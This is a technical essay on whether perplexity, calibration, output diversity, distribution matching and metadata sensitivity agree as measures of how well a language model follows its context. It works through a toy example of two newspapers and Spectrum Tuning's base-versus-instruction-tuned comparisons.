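# Do measures of how well a language model can be conditioned agree, and do they measure one thing?

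## What it means to condition a language model, and why it is measured

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. *Out of One, Many* (2022) illustrates this with GPT-3. After "Can you come", "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, and changing one word, to "Can you eat", reverses the two. The model is thus a conditional distribution $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$. To generate longer text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

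Conditioning means supplying context so that the model's output distribution becomes the distribution given that context. Take a news article. The context is a short header, say "The New York Times, March 12, 2019", and the model has to supply the rest. An ideal predictor would return

$$p(\text{article} \mid \text{outlet}, \text{date}) = \frac{p(\text{outlet}, \text{date}, \text{article})}{p(\text{outlet}, \text{date})},$$

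which is the spread of articles the paper might have run that day, each with its proper probability. Swap the outlet for a tabloid and the sentences should get shorter. Move the date back to 1962 and the websites should vanish. The example is convenient because it has something like a right answer: the paper did print certain articles on that date, and anyone who holds them can check how much probability the model gave them.

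Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a model based on this structure. They split each news article into domain, date, authors, headline and body. During training they randomly varied which fields served as context and which the model had to predict, and sometimes left fields out. Grover could then write a body from a headline and a date, or propose an author for a finished body. On articles from April 2019, a month after the training data ended, Grover predicted the body text better with the metadata than without it.

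Most models have no such fields, and the header is just more text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a prompt therefore conditions on an observation and never on the fact behind it. The words "New York Times" at the top of a page are weaker evidence than the address nytimes.com, and even the address could be fake or wrong. A good predictor has to average over the sources $s$ that might have produced the header:

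$$p(\text{article} \mid \text{header}) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid \text{header})\, p(\text{article} \mid s, \text{header}).$$

A stronger reaction to a label is not always better. For example, if a fifth of the pages with a particular header were parodies, a model given that header should produce a parody one time in five.

### Base models as simulators of many authors

Developers make a base model by training a network only to predict the next token of a very large text corpus. Millions of people wrote that corpus, mostly without labels identifying them. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the rest of that speaker's text easier to predict. Training might therefore reward the network for working out who is writing. This reasoning supports the view that base models are simulators,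 meaning that the network has learned to continue text in the manner of any of a great many authors and the context selects among them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, adopts a version of this view.

Hubinger and colleagues think a sufficiently good predictor of text needs some model of the world as well as of the people writing about it, because what a reporter files on March 12 depends on what happened on March 11. They compare the training corpus to a camera, since information about the world reaches the network only through what people posted and what the developers then scraped and filtered. They offer this account as one hypothesis among several. Others are that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics or an agent with its own goals.

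It is also easy to read too much into the word "simulator". Drawing tokens one after another produces a run of some text-generating process, but that does not mean the network internally steps through the events of March 2019. Tests of a model's outputs can show how well it predicts under various conditions, but not how it does so.

### Why post-training might weaken conditioning

Almost everyone who chats with a language model uses a post-trained model, which is a base model that developers have trained further to act as an assistant. They may use instruction tuning (examples of prompts paired with good responses), preference training (comparisons of better and worse responses) or reinforcement learning (a numerical reward for each response). Marks and colleagues describe this stage as drawing out and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can produce.

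The worry is that the target has changed. Pre-training rewards the likely continuation and post-training rewards the good one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the arithmetic for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. With $r(x,y)$ as the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

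where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the base model gives probability 0.6 to a dry opening for the *Times* article and 0.4 to a lively one, and raters like the lively one better by a tenth of a point. At $\beta = 1$ the lively opening rises to 0.42. At $\beta = 10$ it has 0.64, and at $\beta = 50$ it has 0.99. Nothing about the *Times* has changed. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, so the formula gives the direction of the pull and not its size in any particular model.

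More charitably, this kind of fine-tuning can be read as adding a condition. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with $e^{\beta r}$ in place of the likelihood, and Hubinger and colleagues count such fine-tuning as another way of conditioning a model, though they are unsure how well the view of the model as a predictor still applies afterwards. The tuned model might then be returning the distribution of *Times* articles *given that a rater would approve*. That is still a conditional distribution, but the user never asked for the extra condition and has no obvious way to remove it. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* describes the same problem with the example of asking ChatGPT for plausible news articles from 2030, where the reply may be a forecast or just the kind of thing an assistant says when asked for one.

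Instruction tuning changes a model's target from the likely answer to the good answer. When the two are the same, this change does no harm and can help. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models reproduce the spread of human answers, found that instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. Base models did better on questions where people were divided.

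Across a wider range of behaviour, post-training on balance makes models worse at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and computed how much probability each model gave to what the participants did. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted this behaviour better than its post-trained version. The average effect was small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, but within the Qwen family the gap for instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also reports harm on factual questions. In one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from under 2 percentage points before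 post-training to about 26 afterwards.

Further training does not in itself seem to be the cause. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from earlier experiments, and found that the fine-tuning improved its predictions of behaviour on unfamiliar tasks by 0.28 standard deviations. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training a model to reproduce human responses made its output harder to distinguish from people's. Training it to *prefer* the same people's responses over its own had smaller and less consistent effects. Preference training rewards an answer, which is different from fitting the distribution the answer came from, even when the answers are the same.

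The discussion so far doesn't distinguish a narrow default from a lost ability. An assistant asked for "a news article", with no outlet named, may produce the same neutral news-agency prose every time. This shows its default but is little evidence of whether it can still write a tabloid piece when given a tabloid's header. Dierking and colleagues insist on this distinction, and note that a model can have a narrow default and remain fully steerable.

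Their experiment suggests that enough pressure damages both. They fine-tuned three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) towards one side of everyday value questions, such as individualism over collectivism, and tested checkpoints during training. The models' defaults shifted almost immediately. With more training, the models also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the opposing side, including on topics absent from the training set. Most of these failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the opposing view, and refusals explained only a small share. A little fine-tuning on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the defaults mostly unchanged. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, which commercial post-training usually is not, so the result shows that conditioning can fail in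 this way but doesn't measure how badly it has failed in any product.

### Five measures and one question

Some safety researchers hope to get useful work from a language model by having it predict what a trustworthy person or a careful research group would write. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to draw human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from language models. The approach requires the model to be a predictor, meaning that its outputs estimate what would be observed and are not chosen for their effects. If the model is no longer a predictor after post-training, what it writes as a careful researcher is no longer evidence of what such a researcher would write.

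"Conditionability" is a convenient label for the ability at stake, not an established technical term. It means how accurately a model's output distribution follows the conditions it is given, over many kinds of condition. Researchers have no single test for it. They have five families of measure, which the news example can illustrate:

- Perplexity is low when the model gave high probability to the text that in fact appeared, here the articles the paper really printed.
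- Calibration is good when stated or implied probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events the model rates at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time.
- Diversity is how much repeated outputs to the same prompt differ, which is to say whether a hundred runs from one header give a hundred articles or one article a hundred times.
- Distribution matching is the closeness of the model's output distribution to a known target, such as the answers the paper's readers gave in a survey.
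- Metadata sensitivity is how far, and how correctly, the predictions change when the outlet or the date changes.

It would be useful to know whether a post-trained model that keeps its score on one of these tests can be assumed to have kept its scores on the others, because some of the tests take much more work than others. Measuring perplexity requires only fresh text and access to the model's probabilities. A fair test of metadata requires text whose source and date somebody has verified, plus some idea of how much difference the label should make.

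No published study appears to have taken all five measures on one set of models. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues came closest in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025). They measured prediction loss on their own tasks, calibration, diversity, distribution matching and the ability to adapt to new information in the prompt, using base and post-trained versions of three model families. They did not test source or date labels, or perplexity on general text. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues measured perplexity, diversity and distribution matching in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), using twelve models that were all already post-trained at the start. (The "calibration" in their title means distribution matching, not the agreement of confidence with accuracy.) Even single pairs of measures have had little attention. In August 2026, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe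 wrote in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that, to their knowledge, nobody had examined how the variety of a model's wording relates to its calibration.

The five scores may be noisy measurements of a single underlying property. If so, a developer could run the easiest test and rely on it for the rest. Sorensen and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse than their base versions on loss, calibration, diversity and distribution matching. A single property would explain this pattern, but so would a training recipe that damaged several unrelated abilities at once.

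The measures may instead reflect several separate properties. A model could still predict *Times* prose well, and so have a low perplexity, even though the date in the header no longer affected what it wrote. Results from Proskurina and colleagues give some support for this. In their three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned models' repeated explanations of an answer were less varied on every benchmark, but their stated confidence was better calibrated in some cases and worse in others. If the properties are separate, a good score on one measure is evidence only about the kind of condition that measure tests.

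Conditionability may also be a useful index of unlike parts. A pilot's medical examination covers eyesight, hearing and blood pressure because the job needs all three, not because a single hidden quantity produces them. A combined score for language models could work the same way, and it could be worth having even if its parts were uncorrelated. Its weights would have to depend on the intended use, though. How well a model conditions on the date would matter a great deal for forecasting the news and perhaps very little for simulating a survey. Each part would also have to be measured, since the others could not substitute for it.

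## What the five measures compute, and when they must agree

Suppose two newspapers, A and B, publish equally many editorials on a proposed tax. Nine in ten of A's editorials say yes to the tax, and one in ten of B's do. A language model receives the name of the paper and has to predict the answer. The problem is small enough to work out every measure by hand, and three imaginary models are enough to show how the measures can part ways:

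- The ideal model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for paper A and 0.1 for paper B.
- The label-blind model gives 0.5 whichever paper it is.
- The sharpened model gives 0.99 and 0.01. Sharpening is a shift of probability towards the outputs that were already most likely.

Below, $p$ stands for the true frequencies and $q$ for the model's probabilities. $Y$ is the text to predict, $C$ the context, and $F$ a label such as the paper's name.

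### Log loss and perplexity

Log loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the text that occurred. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and perplexity is $e$ raised to that number. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A perplexity of 20 means the model did as well as a blind choice among 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

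The ideal model's log loss on the editorials is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$ nats, a perplexity of 1.38. The label-blind model's is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, a perplexity of 2. The sharpened model's is 0.470 nats, because its loss is slightly lower than the ideal model's when a paper takes its usual line but rises to 4.6 nats when a paper doesn't.

Log loss belongs to a family of scores that statisticians call strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define these as scores on which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting exactly what they believe, and worse by reporting anything else. For log loss the reason fits on one line:

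$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q(Y)] = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that no model can remove. $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. The ideal model's loss of 0.325 nats is all entropy. Divergence adds 0.368 nats to this for the label-blind model and 0.144 nats for the sharpened model.

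### Calibration and the Brier score

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$. Sorensen and colleagues use ten bins. The sharpened model is 99 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, so its ECE is 0.09. The ideal model scores zero. So does the label-blind model, which is 50 per cent confident and right half the time.

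That last zero is expected, because ECE is not a proper score. Weather forecasters have long known that they can exploit this by forecasting the long-run frequency of rain every day. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that such a forecast is always calibrated, though few people would think it informative.

The Brier score closes the loophole. For yes/no questions it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Group the predictions by stated probability $q_k$, and let $n_k$ be the size of each group and $\bar y_k$ the frequency of "yes" in it. Then, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out,

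$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar y_k)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\, \bar y_k(1-\bar y_k).$$

The first term is miscalibration. The second, refinement, is small when the groups are nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no". Refinement is in turn the uncertainty of the overall base rate minus *resolution*, which measures how far the groups spread out around that base rate. So the score is uncertainty minus resolution plus miscalibration:

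- ideal: $0.25 - 0.16 + 0 = 0.09$
- label-blind: $0.25 - 0 + 0 = 0.25$
- sharpened: $0.25 - 0.16 + 0.0081 = 0.0981$

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score for a finite set of outcomes splits in this way, log loss included.

The split matters because one fault is easier to repair than the other. The sharpened model has all of the ideal model's resolution. Its 99 per cent predictions come true 90 per cent of the time, so relabelling 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.01 as 0.1 would turn it into the ideal model. According to *Proper Calibeating* (2026), refinement is the lowest score anyone can reach by keeping the same groups and changing only the numbers attached to them. Relabelling cannot help the label-blind model, because that model puts both papers in one group. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this kind of error grouping loss and treats it separately from calibration loss.

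### Diversity

The usual theoretical measure of diversity is the entropy of the model's own outputs,

$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y),$$

averaged over contexts. For the three models it is 0.325, 0.693 and 0.056 nats. Nobody can add up this sum over every possible article, so for long texts a researcher draws samples from the model and averages the negative log-probability that the model gives to its own samples.

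Sorensen and colleagues use a simpler method based on counting. They draw 100 completions of a prompt, use a program to check which are valid, and report the share of valid completions that are distinct. They also report the *yield*, the number of distinct valid completions. The yield depends on which outputs appear but not in what proportion, so over 100 draws for paper A, the ideal model and the label-blind model would almost certainly both have a yield of two.

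The entropy formula contains $q$ but not $p$, so it takes no account of the real editorials and can't by itself show whether a model has too much variety or too little. Uniform noise has the highest entropy. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) multiplies its diversity score by a coherence term for this reason, as random tokens would otherwise score as highly diverse.

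What diversity needs is a target, and Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study one. A model is *entropy calibrated* when the entropy of its outputs equals its log loss on human text:

$$H(q) = \mathbb{E}_p[-\log q(Y)].$$

A model's text tends towards incoherence if its entropy is above its log loss, and towards repetition if its entropy is below. The sharpened model is far too repetitive, with an entropy of 0.056 and a log loss of 0.470. The ideal model passes this test, but so does the label-blind model, whose entropy and log loss are both 0.693.

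### Distribution matching

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the model's distribution with a target by way of their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and $\ln 2$ when they have no outcome in common. It stays finite even if the model gives zero probability to an answer that people give, where the KL divergence from the human distribution $p$ to the model's distribution $q$ would be infinite. Sorensen and colleagues rescale the model's probabilities for the permitted answers to add up to one, then compare the result with the target. The rescaling hides any probability that the model put on other answers, so they report the total probability on valid answers separately.

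The result depends heavily on the choice of target. Across both papers, half of all editorials say yes. The ideal model's pooled answer is $(0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5$, the sharpened model's is $(0.99 + 0.01)/2 = 0.5$, and the label-blind model gives 0.5 every time, so all three match the pooled target exactly. But their divergences from each paper's own distribution are 0 for the ideal model, 0.022 nats for the sharpened model and 0.102 nats for the label-blind model. Similarly, a model could reproduce a country's overall survey answers while giving identical answers for every region.

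### Metadata sensitivity

The natural measure of how much use a model makes of a label is the drop in its log loss when the label is added to the context:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid C)] - \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid C, F)].$$

For a perfect predictor each loss equals the corresponding entropy, and the drop becomes

$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C),$$

the conditional mutual information between the text and the label, given the context. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use this quantity to analyse models that receive labels throughout pre-training. They prove that a model which ignores the label can never bring its loss on a stretch of text below $H(Y \mid C)$, whereas one that uses the label can get down to $H(Y \mid C, F)$. Their labels describe features of the upcoming text and not its source or date, but the proof doesn't depend on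 what the label is.

In the example, the paper's name carries $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$ nats of information. If all three models answer 0.5 when no paper is named, then naming the paper lowers the ideal model's loss by the full 0.368 nats, lowers the sharpened model's by 0.224 nats, and leaves the label-blind model's unchanged.

A label adds only the information that the context has not already provided. In Castillo and colleagues' example of a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit, the preceding words give clues to the source even without a label. If the opening lines of an editorial already made one of the two newspapers 90 per cent likely, the name would add only 0.146 nats. Small drops can therefore be correct, particularly late in a long article whose style has made its origin obvious.

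Large drops can be misleading as well. For an imperfect model the drop is

$$\Delta = I(Y;F \mid C) + D_{\text{without}} - D_{\text{with}},$$

where the two $D$ terms are its average KL divergences from the truth without and with the label. Take a model that answers perfectly when the paper is named but gives "yes" 0.99 when it isn't. Its drop is 1.98 nats, more than five times the information in the label, and the excess comes entirely from its being so bad without one. Reporting both losses alongside the difference exposes this. Nor is the sheer movement of the predictions a good substitute: changing the name from B to A moves the sharpened model's "yes" by 98 percentage points and the ideal model's by 80.

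Mutual information also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. An outlet's name encrypted with a strong cipher has exactly the same mutual information with the article as the name in plain English, though no practical model could use the encrypted name. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) addresses this by replacing each entropy with the lowest log loss that any model in a restricted family can reach. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the idea to what an additional input contributes beyond a baseline, as when a label is added to a context. Nobody knows $p$ for real articles, so the drop in log loss that a label gives the strongest available model is usually the only measure of how informative the label is.

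### Why a perfect predictor satisfies every measure

If $q$ equals $p$ for every context, with and without the label, then the KL divergence is zero and log loss is at its minimum. Every forecast is then a true conditional probability, and Bröcker shows that these are always calibrated. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero for each paper and therefore for both together. Adding the label lowers the loss by exactly the information the label contains.

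A perfect predictor's outputs have the same entropy as the data. If a newspaper prints nearly the same notice about bin collections every week, a perfect predictor of that newspaper writes nearly the same notice every time. A tester who marked it down for lack of variety would be penalising it for matching the data.

This agreement requires all five scores to refer to the same $p$. Perplexity on web text compares a model with what people post, while a survey target records what a sample of the population answered. A model could be perfect on the first and miss the second because the populations differ, not because the model lacks ability.

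A model must be a perfect predictor if its log loss is at its lowest possible value or its divergence is zero within every condition. Zero ECE, the right entropy and a perfect pooled match don't guarantee perfect prediction.

A nearly perfect log loss guarantees less for long texts than for short answers. If a model's log loss on a one-word answer is 0.01 nats above the floor, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that on average its probabilities are within about 7 percentage points of the truth, so the other scores cannot be far off. Over a 1,000-token article, the same excess per token adds up to 10 nats, and the inequality no longer limits the difference. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in the worst case, a small excess loss puts almost no limit on the entropy of long generations. Entropy also rises in practice: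 GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, but the equivalent figure for its own long outputs was 61.2. During generation the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so small errors become part of the context and accumulate.

### How imperfect models change places

Here are the scores of the three models side by side.

| Measure | Ideal | Label-blind | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.470 |
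| Perplexity | 1.38 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.098 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Output entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| JSD from the pooled answers (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JSD within each paper (nats) | 0 | 0.102 | 0.022 |
| Drop in log loss from the label (nats) | 0.368 | 0 | 0.224 |

The sharpened model has a much better log loss than the label-blind model but a worse ECE. If higher entropy counts as better, the label-blind model ranks above even the ideal one, and all three models score the same on pooled matching. So a model can have perfect calibration and a perfect pooled match, and even pass the entropy test, without being conditionable at all. The label-blind model is not conditionable because its probabilities stay the same when the names of the papers are swapped.

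*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows the same problem in simulated weather forecasts. An ideal forecaster knows the current state of the atmosphere, and a "climatological" forecaster issues the long-run distribution every day. A standard calibration check did not distinguish them over 10,000 forecasts. The paper also describes a forecaster who uses the state of the atmosphere with its sign reversed. The counterpart here is a model that gives "yes" 0.1 for paper A and 0.9 for paper B. Its output entropy is exactly right, at 0.325 nats, and it matches the pooled answers exactly, but its log loss is 2.08 nats and its ECE is 0.8. The paper recommends choosing the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated, which would select the ideal model here, whereas choosing by sharpness alone would select the sharpened one.

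Even proper scores can disagree about imperfect models, as Bröcker suspected. If the sharpened model's probabilities become more extreme, at 0.9999 and 0.0001, its log loss rises to 0.921 nats, worse than the label-blind model's, but its Brier score is 0.100, still far better than the label-blind model's 0.250. The scores disagree because the squared gap in the Brier score can never exceed 1, whereas log loss grows without limit as a model becomes more certain of something false. Which ranking is preferable depends on how much damage a confident mistake would do.

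Text length also makes the measures diverge. Suppose the yes/no answer comes at the end of a 1,000-token article that the ideal and label-blind models otherwise predict equally well. The 0.368-nat difference between them is then averaged over 1,000 tokens, so their perplexities differ by less than 0.04 per cent, even though the label-blind model makes no use of the label.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives an extreme example of this. The paper is about images, but the same arithmetic applies to text. Suppose a mixture draws each document from a good model 1 per cent of the time and from pure noise 99 per cent of the time. Nearly everything it generates is rubbish, but compared with the good model it loses at most $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats of log-probability on a whole document, or under 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. It would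 also still condition well, because a real opening paragraph is so much more probable under the good model than under the noise that the mixture's predictions after it would be almost entirely those of the good model. A tester who only sampled from an empty prompt would therefore reject a usable predictor. A lookup table of stored articles would have the opposite problem, producing fluent and varied text but having a very high log loss on any article it had not stored.

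### What each measure requires

| Measure | Needed from the model | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, perplexity | Token probabilities | Fresh text from the source in question |
| ECE, Brier score | A probability for each answer, from the tokens or stated in words | The correct answers |
| Output entropy | Token probabilities, plus samples if the outputs are long | Nothing |
| Distinct outputs, yield | Samples | A way to check validity |
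| Jensen–Shannon divergence | A probability for each answer, or many samples | A known target, preferably for each condition |
| Metadata sensitivity | Token probabilities for the same text with and without the label | Text with verified labels |

If a model's interface returns only text, a tester cannot compute log loss, or metadata sensitivity in the form given above. The tester then has to estimate probabilities by sampling, which takes many draws. If asked about paper A ten times, the ideal model will answer "yes" every time in about 35 per cent of such trials, so ten identical answers are only weak evidence of sharpening. The tester can also ask the model to state its confidence, but this may differ from the probability the model gives to the answer.

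Even when the probabilities are available, log losses are comparable only if they are averaged over the same unit and computed on the same text. Models with different tokenizers average over different numbers of tokens, so Khoriaty and colleagues divide by bytes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix up the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the forecasts. A lower perplexity on paper A than on paper B, for example, may only mean that A's prose is more predictable.

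## Several measures taken on the same models: the Spectrum Tuning study

Sorensen and colleagues released *Spectrum Tuning* in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested three open model families: Google's Gemma-3-12B, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). For each family, they compared the base model, the developer's instruction-tuned version, and a version they trained themselves from the base model. They evaluated all nine models with every kind of measure except metadata sensitivity.

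Spectrum Tuning aimed to show that ordinary post-training damages prediction on questions with many valid answers, and to repair the damage. It did not examine whether its measures agree, so the comparisons between them here come from reading its tables side by side, not from the paper's own conclusions.

### Spectrum Suite and the training method

A prompt with a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" mostly brings out a skill the model already has. Sorensen and colleagues call this capability elicitation. A prompt with a few of one person's emails instead provides information the model could not have learned in training, which is how this person writes. The model has to start with predictions that cover many possible writers and narrow them down as it reads. This is in-context steerability, the ability to override prior predictions using new information in the prompt.

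The Spectrum Tuning study introduced Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from more than 40 data sources, for testing and training. Many tasks contain a series of one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgements about whether a remark is ironic. Others consist of interchangeable texts such as haikus, draws from a random process such as a biased coin, or uncertain predictions such as who survived the *Titanic*.

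Every task begins with a description, followed by a series of outputs, each with an input if it needs one. In the flight task, the description states that one traveller made all the choices that follow. Each input lists three flights with their times, stops and prices, and the output is the number of the flight the traveller picked. Predicting the first choice is close to guessing, but after seeing eight or nine, a good predictor should have learned whether this traveller cares about the price or the stops.

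Spectrum Tuning trains a base model on such sequences:

1. Draw a task, its description and a set of its examples.
2. Shuffle the examples.
3. Put the description at the front with probability 0.8, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Compute the log loss on the output tokens only, including the marker that closes each output. If the description is missing, skip the first output too, since nothing in the context indicates what to expect.
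5. Update the model's weights, and stop after one pass through the data.

The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it minimises its loss by giving every possible output its true probability. One training task asks for a random country in Asia. A base model tends to favour countries that web text mentions often, and an instruction-tuned model often gives the same country every time. Both tendencies raise the loss when the countries are listed in random order. On later outputs the model can lower its loss further by learning from the examples it has already seen. The single training pass matters because a model that fits the particular samples too closely no longer estimates the distribution they came from.

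The test tasks come from sources that the training tasks do not use.

### Where the measures fall together

For the steerability tests, Sorensen and colleagues gave each model a description and earlier examples in its context, then measured accuracy and log loss on the next output. They tried three prompt formats on each instruction-tuned model and kept the best one, so that an awkward format wouldn't worsen the model's results.

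Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. (The published counts add up to 75.) Two of the 7 gains were on predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains a model to do. Instruction tuning worsened log loss more consistently than accuracy. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, log loss was worse in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it was worse in 11, the same in 11 and better in 3. On free text, instruction tuning raised the loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

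To check whether instruction-tuned models simply cope badly with prompts full of examples, Sorensen and colleagues ran the same procedure on eight ordinary ability tests, including school science and reading comprehension. Instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only 2. The tuned models could still use examples to work out what a task was, but they had more trouble when the examples contained information that should have changed their expectations.

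A different kind of test gives a similar but less uniform result. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) measured how often models go along with a belief stated in the prompt that contradicts their usual answer. Most base models did so at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version went along with the belief 18.1 per cent more. Going along with a belief is not always good conditioning, though, since it may also come from a general tendency to agree.

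The other measures in *Spectrum Tuning* moved in the same direction as steerability for Gemma and Qwen. ECE got worse for both models on all five test tasks. Gemma's ECE on individual answers to the World Values Survey rose from 0.015 to 0.223. Distribution matching got worse on all seven datasets, which include national survey answers, personality questionnaires and people's interest in particular books.

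The instruction-tuned models' answers were also much less varied. On 22 tasks with easily checked answers, such as naming a prime number or a make of car, the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen gave only five or six distinct valid answers in 100 attempts when given a description but no examples. In a human evaluation of Gemma alone on 200 open-ended chat prompts, the instruction-tuned model also gave fewer distinct valid replies than the base model given a few example chats.

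The same models improved on most tests of knowledge and instruction following, so general deterioration can't explain this pattern. Gemma's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, rose from 0.448 to 0.592. The measures of conditioning fell together while general ability rose, which is at least what one would expect if they shared a cause separate from general ability.

It is less clear what that cause might be. Sorensen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, that reinforcement learning pushes probability onto the highest-reward output and that most instruction-tuning tasks have a single right answer. They could not separate the two because they tested finished models and not the stages in between. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared those stages for distribution matching on the OLMo-2 models. It used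 total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Matching worsened at every stage, including supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward.

The measures also tend to improve together. Compared with the base models, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower log loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. They matched target distributions better in 10 of 21 cases and worse in 1. They had the best calibration of the three versions in 9 of 15 cases, and the highest yield (the number of distinct valid answers) in 8 of 9 settings. This is weaker evidence for a single property than it looks, because Spectrum Tuning minimises log loss over many kinds of distribution, and a model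 that gets closer to the true distribution should improve on all these scores even if the abilities behind them are unconnected.

### The Llama exception

Averaging the published results for each model family makes the differences between the measures easier to see. Sorensen and colleagues do not report these averages. Each cell gives the base model's result first and the instruction-tuned model's second. The first three rows average the same five multiple-choice tasks, and the last row averages the seven distribution-matching datasets.

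| Average | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.0 → 42.7 | 45.4 → 44.1 | 40.5 → 41.1 |
| Log loss | 1.53 → 5.08 | 1.56 → 4.41 | 1.64 → 1.69 |
| ECE | 0.039 → 0.218 | 0.035 → 0.183 | 0.053 → 0.037 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.083 → 0.263 | 0.075 → 0.273 | 0.090 → 0.150 |

Accuracy barely changes in any family, even where the log loss triples. On these tasks the instruction-tuned Gemma picks the right answer about as often as before, but it gives far too little probability to the answers it doesn't pick, like the sharpened model in the example of the two newspapers. Recording only accuracy would miss most of this damage.

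Llama is the case where calibration and distribution matching separate. Its instruction-tuned version has a lower ECE than its base on four of the five tasks, but a worse divergence on six of the seven datasets. (The seventh is a task about drawing coloured balls from an urn, where the divergence falls from 0.124 to 0.086. Sorensen and colleagues nevertheless write that instruction tuning worsened matching on all tasks.)

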